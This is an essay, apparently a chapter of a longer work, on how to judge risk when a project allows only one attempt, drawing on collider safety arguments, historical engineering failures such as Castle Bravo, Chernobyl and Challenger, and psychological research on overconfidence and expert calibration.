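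These comparisons are rough. Physicists who expect critics to attack a safety report probably check it more carefully than the average biomedical paper is checked, and many errors in published papers do not affect the main conclusion. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Still, the records make it hard to believe that only one argument in a billion is flawed.

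A report can be wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory of the Earth's heat left out radioactivity, which nobody had discovered, so his estimate of the planet's age was far too low. The physicists who underestimated the Castle Bravo bomb understood the theory but left a reaction out of their model. A calculation error in a standard search routine in the programming language Java went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very long lists. Careful arithmetic protects only against errors in calculation.

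The other unknown, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, has no comparable record behind it. Ord and colleagues say that it is generally even harder to estimate, and the result depends on it heavily. The following figures keep the report's one in a billion and the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
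|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the bottom two rows, allowing for flaws makes little or no difference. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall, and the same may be true of a flawed proof that the planet is safe. The formula shows that a safety report alone is not enough to justify the tiny risk it gives. Someone also has to explain why disaster would be unlikely even if the report were wrong.

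A second argument can supply that explanation if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed would both fail one time in a million, which would bring the overall risk in the example down to about two in a billion. But if both rely on an assumption that has one chance in 10,000 of being false, they fail together at least that often, and the overall risk is still about one in ten million. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption would not remove this correlated error.

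### The collider safety case

Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might produce a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would turn the Earth into more strange matter. Physicists usually reply that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many of them more energetic, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

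Physicists used a version of this argument to put the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York below two in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the two-in-a-billion limit.

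The argument that the collider was safe had a gap that the experts missed. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however many others have been destroyed. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. The episode suggests that flawed safety arguments are fairly common, although correcting this one revealed no danger.

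The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, changed several times before the machine started in 2008. The legal scholar Johnson (2017) traces the changes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the Large Hadron Collider might make one if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

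In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a layered argument that black holes made in a particle collider would be harmless. The black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each layer addresses the possibility that the one before it is wrong.

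Ord and colleagues still concluded that the report should not be the final word. Their calculation starts from a limit on expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a risk of about 1.5 in ten million of a disaster that kills everyone. If the safety case had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be less than 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

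The limit of 1,000 was only an illustration, and someone who chose another limit, or gave more weight to the cosmic rays, could reasonably have approved the experiment. But CERN did not present the decision as a choice between limits. Its chief scientific officer told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero, not very small. Mangano once gave a figure of less than one in 10^40, but that was the chance that a certain type of star would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. It did not include the chance that the physicists had misunderstood black holes or stars.

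The collider has since run for years without causing a catastrophe. This cannot show who was right about the risk, because a safe run was almost certain whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a million or one in a billion.

### Weak evidence for a warning, strong evidence for safety

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) considers the people who receive a warning. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before they can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to present harms. Price argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the doomsday with the certainty that such high stakes require, especially when some leading AI researchers were worried. He takes no position on how likely it is.

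Price's principle requires only weak evidence for a warning but strong evidence for a reassurance. This can look like a double standard, but both requirements follow from the same threshold. In the earlier example, where the loss is a thousand times the benefit, a 1 per cent chance of disaster is ten times too high, so a 1 per cent warning is worth acting on and a 99 per cent assurance of safety is inadequate. Hospitals and courts already treat evidence this way. Emergency rooms treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

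The evidence needed to investigate a warning can be weaker than the evidence needed to stop a project. Suppose the project's benefit is B, the probability of a fatal danger is p, and the resulting loss, L, would be 1,000B. An inquiry that costs a tenth of B and would detect half of all fatal dangers is worth holding if p × ½ × L is greater than B/10, which means any risk above one in 5,000. The project itself should stop only if the risk reaches about one in 1,000. If the risk is between those figures, it makes sense to fund the inquiry even though the project is probably acceptable.

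A researcher can think a warning is 98 per cent likely to be mistaken and still vote to delay. People go wrong when they assume that enough evidence to take a warning seriously is also enough to believe it, or when they take a colleague's vote to delay as a prediction of disaster.

Price advises decision makers to listen to experts, particularly when the message is unwelcome, and cites the engineers whose warning managers overruled before the Challenger launch. This advice is harder to follow when leading experts disagree, as Price says they do about AI. He answers that those who want to disregard the danger need to be much surer than those who warn of it.

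### Would tiny probabilities forbid everything?

If the standard of evidence is low enough, every imaginable disaster might meet it. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts the promise, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minuscule chance of receiving it seems worth more than the wallet. The same reasoning applies to threats. If people can claim that L is as large as they like, they can make B/L as small as they like, and no project could ever pass.

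*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the mugging to a pub, where a stranger asks for a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about how many people might live in the future and the minute chance that an everyday act could affect them, rather than on claims of magic.

Ord and colleagues note that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, or that holding on to it won't. With no known mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. The collider was different because published physics described how it might make a black hole. One physicist joked that quantum theory also gave the collider a minuscule chance of producing dragons. Johnson points out that the dragons could be invoked against any activity, whereas critics of the collider were worried about a specific mechanism.

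Cancelling an experiment whenever there is a possible mechanism for disaster does not solve the problem, because the experiment's supporters can claim enormous stakes too. Stephen Hawking called the collider vital if the human race was "not to stultify and eventually die out". If that is even slightly plausible, abandoning the collider also carries a tiny risk of an enormous loss, and somebody has to judge which risk is larger.

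Another approach is to ignore any probability below a fixed cut-off. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million, almost exactly the result of the worked example above. But lottery operators work with smaller probabilities than that. A cut-off also lets risks add up unnoticed. A thousand separate experiments could each pass with a risk just under one in a million, and together they would have nearly a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe.

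Price replies that the problem does not arise for AI, because the probabilities that worried researchers give are far from tiny. The argument then depends on where those probabilities come from. The philosopher David Thorstad complains that people often assign a "nontrivial" probability to a momentous claim without offering new evidence for it. He is criticizing longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future should be a leading priority today. Some of its defenders say that even a 1 per cent chance of an astronomically valuable future makes reducing the risk of extinction hugely important. Thorstad replies that this future depends on several bold claims: that the risk is high now, that it will fall dramatically within a few centuries and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He sees no reason to assume that the probability of all of them being true is anywhere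 near 1 per cent.

He adds that anyone can invent more such claims, for example that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Giving this a 1 per cent chance just because nobody has disproved it would be absurd. Countless incompatible futures are imaginable, so most of them must have extremely low probabilities.

Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticised, replied that his 1 per cent was an illustration and that he had been warning against relying only on the most likely model. He argued that someone who is 99 per cent confident in a model where little is at stake should still ask what follows if it is wrong. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a safety report. Chappell also denied that sceptics' starting probabilities are correct by default until someone persuades the sceptics to change them.

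Both points apply to the collider. Chappell's point supports asking what would happen if the safety argument failed. Thorstad's applies to the answer, because the one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster after a flaw was assumed without data. Price is right that decision-makers often have nothing better than experts' rough judgements. But a rough number should come with an explanation of how the disaster would happen and what evidence would change the estimate. A warning with such an explanation deserves an inquiry, but the size of the imagined loss is not enough to justify one.

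### More evidence or less biased people

A threshold of 0.1 per cent is a standard for evidence, not for researchers' bias, and improving their character may not be enough to meet it. Fifty rats are too few to reveal a dose that gives cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, as Douglas points out, so even an unbiased pathologist could not have found the effect. More rats would have helped, but a two-year study of 200 costs about $3 million.

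Bias matters because somebody has to judge whether the evidence has reached the threshold. If the loss from failure, L, is 1,000 times the benefit, B, a team that reports a project is 99.95 per cent likely to be safe should go ahead. But if the team is overconfident and such claims come true only 99 per cent of the time, going ahead loses nine times B on average, because the team has misapplied a correct threshold. Outsiders would struggle to notice the overconfidence. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that such claims fail less than once in a thousand times would take about 3,000 of them without a failure, and no field of one-shot problems has anything like that record.

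All five members of the group that assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in 2008 were physicists from CERN's theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later said that there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and called them "a foregone conclusion", though he accepted that the public was entitled to see the arguments. He may have been right, since the evidence from cosmic rays is strong. But if the assessors would have reached the same verdict whatever they found, an outsider can learn nothing about the risk from the verdict itself. A stricter threshold would not help, because the same assessors would decide whether the evidence met it.

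## What went wrong in past projects that allowed only one attempt?

Projects with only one attempt can fail because researchers are biased, because nobody has the relevant knowledge, or because an organisation does not act on what some of its members know. The case for the individual standard would be strong if bias were the usual cause, but reducing bias among researchers would do little about the other two.

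Few of the well-known cases are strictly one-shot problems, since people survived them and tried again. But in each engineering case, people made a decision they could not reverse once they saw the result.

### Two mistakes about one bomb

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, with a yield of 15 megatons. The designers' best guess had been 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website.

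The fuel in the Castle Bravo bomb contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would turn into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but it made up only 40 per cent of the lithium, according to the Brookings Institution's *Castle Bravo*. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to stay inert. It also turned into tritium, far faster than they had thought possible (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). Physicists could have measured this reaction in a laboratory, but a designer could be unbiased and still not know which of many accepted facts to measure again.

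Some people involved in the test had allowed for a yield this large. The Archive gives 8 megatons as the most the designers thought possible. However, the scientists running the test had asked them for an upper limit to use in safety planning, and a message sent eleven days before the explosion put that limit at about the actual yield. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger blast.

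The planners made a separate mistake about fallout. They assumed that debris carried into the stratosphere would stay there until it was no longer dangerous. Their main evidence was a test of similar size in 1952, after which they could account for only about 5 per cent of the debris. They had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll on to a ship for that test, but in 1954, with a smaller budget, they planned to avoid evacuations. Radioactive debris landed on inhabited atolls 100 miles or more to the east, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses.

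The planners allowed for error by assuming that dangerous fallout would last for 12 hours instead of 6, and by including smaller particles than earlier studies had suggested. But large particles fell quickly from a cloud 100 miles wide, and these margins did not cover that possibility. A scientist who had watched the 1952 cloud had reported possible fallout from its top, but the planners had treated this as an academic problem.

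Predicting the yield correctly would probably not have protected the islanders. A 7-megaton test a few weeks later produced a cloud that was not much smaller, and every test at Bikini that spring left some fallout on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll. Bias is a more plausible explanation for the mistake about fallout than for the error about lithium. The planners had failed to find the debris from 1952, which told them little about where it was, but they settled on an explanation that made the next test easier to run.

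### Why the atmosphere calculation was safer

Nielsen points out that physicists had earlier got a much more important calculation right, when they concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Manhattan Project physicists examined the question before the Trinity test of July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote the best-known report on it in 1946, though people often date the work to the weeks before the test.

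A nitrogen reaction can spread through the air only if it releases energy faster than the hot gas radiates it away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the three physicists assumed a very high rate. Even at that rate, they calculated that the gas would lose energy faster than the reaction released it. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

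Missing data did less harm here because of what the physicists were trying to show. Bravo's designers wanted to know the actual yield, so a wrong value for one reaction gave them a wrong answer. Konopinski and his colleagues needed to show only that the gains would stay below the losses, so they could make a pessimistic assumption where they lacked a measurement. Such assumptions protect even a physicist who hopes for a particular answer, but they would not have helped if the team had left out an important reaction.

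### Kelvin's narrowing range

Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age shows how ignorance and bias can combine, although it was not a project and nobody's safety depended on it. In 1862 he calculated how long a molten Earth would take to cool to its present state, and got a range of 20 million to 400 million years. The Earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old.

In 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed out that if heat moved more easily through the Earth's interior than Kelvin had assumed, the planet could be billions of years old. Geophysicists have since calculated that this assumption accounts for most of Kelvin's error, and that adding the radioactivity he left out to his model of a solid Earth would hardly have changed his answer.

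Kelvin admitted in reply that his upper limit should perhaps have been 4,000 million years. Two years later, in 1897, he narrowed his range to 20 to 40 million years. A less biased physicist would probably have kept the wider range, even without knowing the Earth's true age.

### Old parts on a new journey

NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993 while the probe was pressurising its fuel tanks. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* explains that the laboratory's mission managers had arranged for the probe to turn off its transmitter first, to protect the transmitter's tubes from the shock. They therefore received no data from the moment of failure.

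The *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) considered about 60 possible failures and found no conclusive evidence for any of them. It settled on leaking oxidizer as the most probable cause by elimination, but could not rule out a faulty pressure regulator, a short circuit or a small explosive part that had broken loose.

If the board that investigated the loss of Mars Observer was right, a change of plan may have mattered more than a bad valve. Engineers originally planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, according to the American Institute of Physics in *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*. Instead, the valves had to keep the chemicals apart for eleven months. An engineer who asked not to be named told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that nothing was wrong with the valves and that nobody had ever intended them to be used that way.

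The probe's builders had adapted a commercial satellite design, and NASA's board thought they had relied too much on parts and procedures that had worked on other missions. The board cited the propulsion system as an example, though it found no direct link between this general reliance and the loss. An engineer with less faith in past success might have asked whether the valves suited the longer wait. The contract also discouraged such questions, because NASA had agreed to a fixed price for what it expected to be minor changes to an existing spacecraft.

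NASA lost the Viking 1 lander in November 1982 through a simpler mistake. Yudkowsky describes it in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which uses several of these cases to argue about AI. Engineers sent the lander new software to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna, so it could no longer receive a correction. Nobody caught the error, though the engineers could have looked up where those instructions were stored. There is no sign that their judgement was biased in a predictable direction.

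### Warnings that people had already given

The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test on 26 April 1986, more than two years after engineers had found a dangerous flaw in its design. Operators shut down a reactor of this type by lowering rods that absorb neutrons into its core. A length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, hung below the absorbing part of each rod. As a rod moved down from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. An emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction for the first few seconds.

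In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that this effect was probably decisive, although nobody knows for certain what started the surge of power. Engineers had measured the effect in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the one at Chernobyl that later exploded. A letter translated on the website Forgotten Chernobyl describes the measurements at Ignalina and mentions slightly smaller effects at Chernobyl.

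The reactor's scientific manager called the effect extremely dangerous and warned that closer analysis would probably reveal other hazards. The chief design engineer told the other plants about the problem and said the design would change, but it did not. He also proposed a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. A Soviet commission later found that his limit would have allowed the equivalent of as few as three to five rods in the core, although the operating rules required at least 15. Many of those involved apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

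According to the Soviet commission's findings, which the IAEA published with its own, calculations in 1980 and 1985 had shown that the reaction would run away if steam replaced the water in the core. The designers had expected the reactor to shut itself down instead. The commission inferred that they knew of the defects but had never worked out how bad the consequences could be. Some accounts go further than these findings and claim that somebody had calculated the explosion in advance.

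An accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975 had also given an earlier warning. Afterward, the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow called for an additional, faster shutdown system, but a government commission recommended only further study and calculations to check whether the existing one was adequate. The authorities blamed the accident on a manufacturing fault, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned its real causes. In 1986 Chernobyl's control rods still took 18 seconds to enter the core. After the explosion, engineers installed a system that took 2.5 seconds.

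The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission under William Rogers found that hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, because cold had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle took off at about 36°F (2°C), and the officials who gave the final approval did not know that the engineers had objected.

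The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. The discussion centred on the flights that had damaged the rings, and these had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The Rogers Commission also counted the flights without damage:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damaged rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

Leaving out the undamaged flights is a well-known kind of error that a more careful analyst would probably have noticed. The managers made a different mistake when they took the safe return of shuttles with damaged rings as evidence that the damage was acceptable. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, mostly from working engineers, to one in 100,000 from management. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and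 lost two.

### How the Moon landing succeeded

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt in July 1969, but NASA had tested as much as possible beforehand. Apollo 8 had orbited the Moon, Apollo 9 had tried out a lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 had taken one to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Before those flights, a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967 had killed three astronauts and led NASA to redesign the capsule.

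Practice also corrected the controllers' judgement. In a simulated landing less than a month before the real one, they called off the descent because of a computer alarm, when they should have continued. They then made a list of which alarms were serious. During the real descent, the lander's computer repeatedly gave a similar alarm, signalling that it was overloaded, and this time the controllers told the crew to go on.

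NASA had succeeded without finding every serious fault. In April 1970 an oxygen tank on Apollo 13 exploded on the way to the Moon. Switches in the tank's heater had failed before launch because they were not designed for the voltage that ground crews used. Earlier missions had flown with the same kind of switch.

### Which errors would less bias have prevented?

The failures involved seven main errors, counting those about Bravo's yield and its fallout separately. The last column is a judgement about what a less biased researcher would probably have done.

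| Error | Main cause | Would a less biased researcher have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo's yield | A reaction that nobody had measured properly | Probably not |
| Bravo's fallout | Too much confidence in one earlier test | Possibly |
| Kelvin's age of the Earth | A wrong model, then overconfidence in it | Not the true age, but probably the false precision |
| Viking 1 | A slip | Probably not |
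| Mars Observer | Parts used in conditions they did not suit | Possibly |
| Chernobyl | Organisations that left a known defect in place | Engineers had already found it |
| Challenger | Managers who overruled a warning | Engineers had already raised it |

Kelvin's false precision is the only one of the seven cases that less bias among researchers would probably have corrected, and it had the least serious consequences. Less bias might also have prevented the harm from Bravo's fallout and the loss of Mars Observer.

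How many of these failures the individual standard would have prevented depends on whose bias it covers. If it applied to managers as well as researchers, it would probably have stopped the Challenger launch. It is less clear whether it would have prevented the Chernobyl accident, because the IAEA's advisers found that the Soviet regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production, and unbiased engineers would have faced the same pressure.

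Hindsight makes all these verdicts less reliable. As in the drawbridge experiment, people who know what went wrong can easily see which warning mattered. Mars Observer's engineers would have had to worry about all 60 of the board's possible failures, and many others. The shuttle had hundreds of parts that could each have destroyed it. We would need to know how many equally serious warnings had come before safe flights to judge whether the warning about the rings should have stood out.

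Even official inquiries can get the cause of a failure wrong. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers accepted a Soviet account that blamed the Chernobyl operators almost entirely, and did not try to develop alternative explanations. Six years later the advisers found that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rule, and they gave more weight to the reactor's design. They still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot after failing to reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test and gone to prison for it, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the advisers were still blaming the staff for conditions that the rules allowed and that operators could not avoid. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the advisers had already conceded part of his case.

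This choice of cases probably also exaggerates how often somebody knew of the problem beforehand. These failures are famous, and several led to long inquiries. Investigators can find memos about a warning that was ignored, but there are none about a fact that nobody thought of.

The record of past one-shot projects contains too few successes for comparison. If the people behind successful projects were just as biased and ignored just as many warnings, these faults would not explain why the other projects failed. To find out, researchers would need to choose a set of projects before anyone knew how they would turn out, and fields with one-shot problems rarely have enough projects for that.

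## How good is expert judgement without feedback?

Famous failures cannot show how often experts are wrong. Psychologists have gathered more systematic evidence by asking people questions with checkable answers and counting the mistakes.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often flawed, while Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied professionals whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected their views to conflict, but found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains reliable clues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

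Klein's firefighting commanders met both conditions. They usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they saw no problem. After ten or more years of fighting fires, their first plan was generally good. Nurses caring for newborns could likewise tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they could not explain how, but interviewers identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

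Misleading feedback can make experience worse than useless. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients and his predictions came true.

Experts cannot tell from their own confidence whether they have met the conditions for reliable judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People tend to be confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can therefore make someone overconfident.

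In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) had already asked why some professions develop real expertise and others do not. Those that did included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, physicists and insurance analysts, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly despite their experience. The successful experts tended to do repetitive tasks with predictable results, judge things rather than human behaviour, and find out whether they had been right. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under particular conditions.

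Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. It encourages overconfidence when people get good feedback on short-term judgements and then make long-term ones about the same subject. An engineer who has correctly predicted how salt behaves in dozens of heating tests has reason for some confidence about the next test, but has had no practice at predicting what salt will do over 10,000 years.

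Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas researchers on one-shot problems do much of their work by explicit calculation. Shanteau also lists physicists among the experts who perform well. But someone still has to judge whether a calculation includes everything that matters, and the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb misjudged this.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas predicted better than professionals in 63 and worse in eight. Banks have replaced judgement with formulas for personal loans, but these fields cannot easily do the same, because a statistician needs a large set of similar cases with known outcomes to build one.

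### How often people are wrong when they feel sure

In the best-known calibration experiments, people give a range instead of a single answer. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to estimate quantities such as total American egg production by giving a range they were 98 per cent sure contained the true figure. According to Yudkowsky's survey, the true figure fell outside the range 426 times in 1,000, whereas well-calibrated people would have missed about 20 times.

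Asking people to be more cautious barely helped. One group gave ranges that were supposed to be 99.9 per cent certain, but the true value fell outside them 40 per cent of the time. Another group gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, and the true value fell outside those 38 per cent of the time. In a later experiment, training reduced the error rate, but it remained far above 2 per cent.

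Other psychologists asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that they were right. Yudkowsky quotes the results for the most confident answers:

| Odds people gave | Share right if well calibrated | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | At least 99.9999% | 90% |

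These results matter for one-shot problems because a safety threshold can easily be a one in 1,000 chance of failure or lower, and people who felt that sure were wrong about one time in five. Yudkowsky rightly exempts probabilities that come from good statistics or a well-confirmed model, such as the odds of winning a lottery.

Experts can do just as badly in their own field. Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But they were all judging the same clay, so a shared error could explain much of the result.

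Physicians who examined 1,531 patients with a cough also overestimated the chance of pneumonia. For the patients they thought most likely to have it, their estimates averaged 88 per cent, but fewer than 20 per cent of those patients had it. The physicians may have estimated high because missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm. That would be a sensible reason to order an X-ray, but it should not affect the estimate.

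Physicists measuring the constants of nature have no comparable reason to favour a particular result. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old measurements with later, more accurate ones and found that physicists had often made their error bars too narrow. In 1929, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. In 1941 he lowered it to 299,776, with the same margin. The true value is about 299,792, so his second figure was off by about four times its stated error and was further from the truth than his first.

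Birge had new measurements, and several of them agreed. Physicists may have searched harder for mistakes when their results differed from the accepted value, and stopped searching once they matched. They could repeat their experiments, but this did not tell them whether their error bars were right, because nobody yet had a much better measurement to compare their results with.

Studies of American weather forecasters in the 1970s found that when they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rained about 70 per cent of the time. The forecasters made hundreds of forecasts a year and found out the next day whether it had rained.

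### Do people reason better when more is at stake?

Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata's experiment in China (1992) reveals little about whether money makes beliefs more accurate, although Yudkowsky cites it as evidence that money does not remove bias. Participants gave the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble. Large sums made them somewhat more cautious, though they continued to overvalue small chances of winning. But the right price depends partly on how much someone enjoys or dislikes risk, so the prices do not directly measure the accuracy of participants' beliefs.

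Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's (1999) review of 74 experiments on financial incentives provides better evidence. Most often, paying people for good performance did not change their average performance. It did help with tasks where extra effort improves results, including some judgement tasks. But Camerer and Hogarth found no replicated study in which higher pay alone stopped people from violating the rules of rational choice.

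Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested much larger incentives in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that commonly produce four kinds of error. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Another was giving the first answer that comes to mind. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Kahneman and Klein report that about half of students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get this problem wrong.

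The highest payments in Nairobi were 100 times the usual amount and more than a month's income. Students who could earn them spent about 40 per cent longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. They improved most on problems where people had to resist an obvious wrong answer. Higher stakes did not come close to removing any of the four errors.

The students evidently tried harder, so laziness does not explain most of their mistakes. They worked alone and for a short time, so the experiment did not test the effects of the extra time and outside review that high stakes can bring to a research project.

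### Why researchers cannot easily judge their own bias

Researchers may not notice these errors by introspection, because people tend to think they are less prone to bias than others are. Psychologists call this the *bias blind spot*. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described well-known biases to participants and asked how prone they and other people were to each one. On most of the biases, participants thought others were worse.

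More intelligent participants also had the blind spot, and theirs was if anything slightly larger. Because they might really have been less biased, West and colleagues also gave people problems that reveal the biases. Those without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. The study shows that a clever person's belief in their own objectivity is poor evidence for it, though the link with intelligence was too small to show that clever people are more biased.

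This makes it hard to tell whether someone meets the individual standard. Someone who sincerely reports having overcome their biases may have done so or may just be unable to see them, and a one-shot problem has no outcome that would show which. Yudkowsky notes that people in anchoring experiments, similarly, usually deny that an irrelevant number influenced them, even when the experiment shows that it did.

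### Are these errors really biases?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that many supposed biases are sensible strategies, or result from how psychologists ask their questions. His best-known target is a problem about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. In one experiment, 89 per cent of students thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Their answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

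Gigerenzer points out that far fewer people make this mistake when the question is about numbers. When asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, most people see that the second group cannot be larger. People may also take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, which is a reasonable reading in ordinary conversation.

Yudkowsky answers with an experiment that is harder to misunderstand. Students could win $25 if the sequence of colours they chose appeared in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never win unless the shorter one won too. Yet 65 per cent of the students bet on the longer sequence, which looks more typical of a mostly green die. Gigerenzer is probably right that the wording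 makes the Linda result look worse than it should, but the wording does not explain the whole error.

Gigerenzer's objection to the evidence on overconfidence is stronger. Quiz questions are often tricky because quiz writers prefer surprising facts. Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting (1991) gave students a typical set of general-knowledge questions, and the students' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. When the students then judged which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger, their confidence matched their accuracy almost exactly.

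The same criticism applies to the question about causes of death. Almost a third of the participants gave odds above 50 to 1 that murder was more common than suicide, when in fact suicide was more common. Newspapers report murders more often, so the participants' usual clue, how often they heard about a cause of death, misled them. They might have looked better on a random selection of causes.

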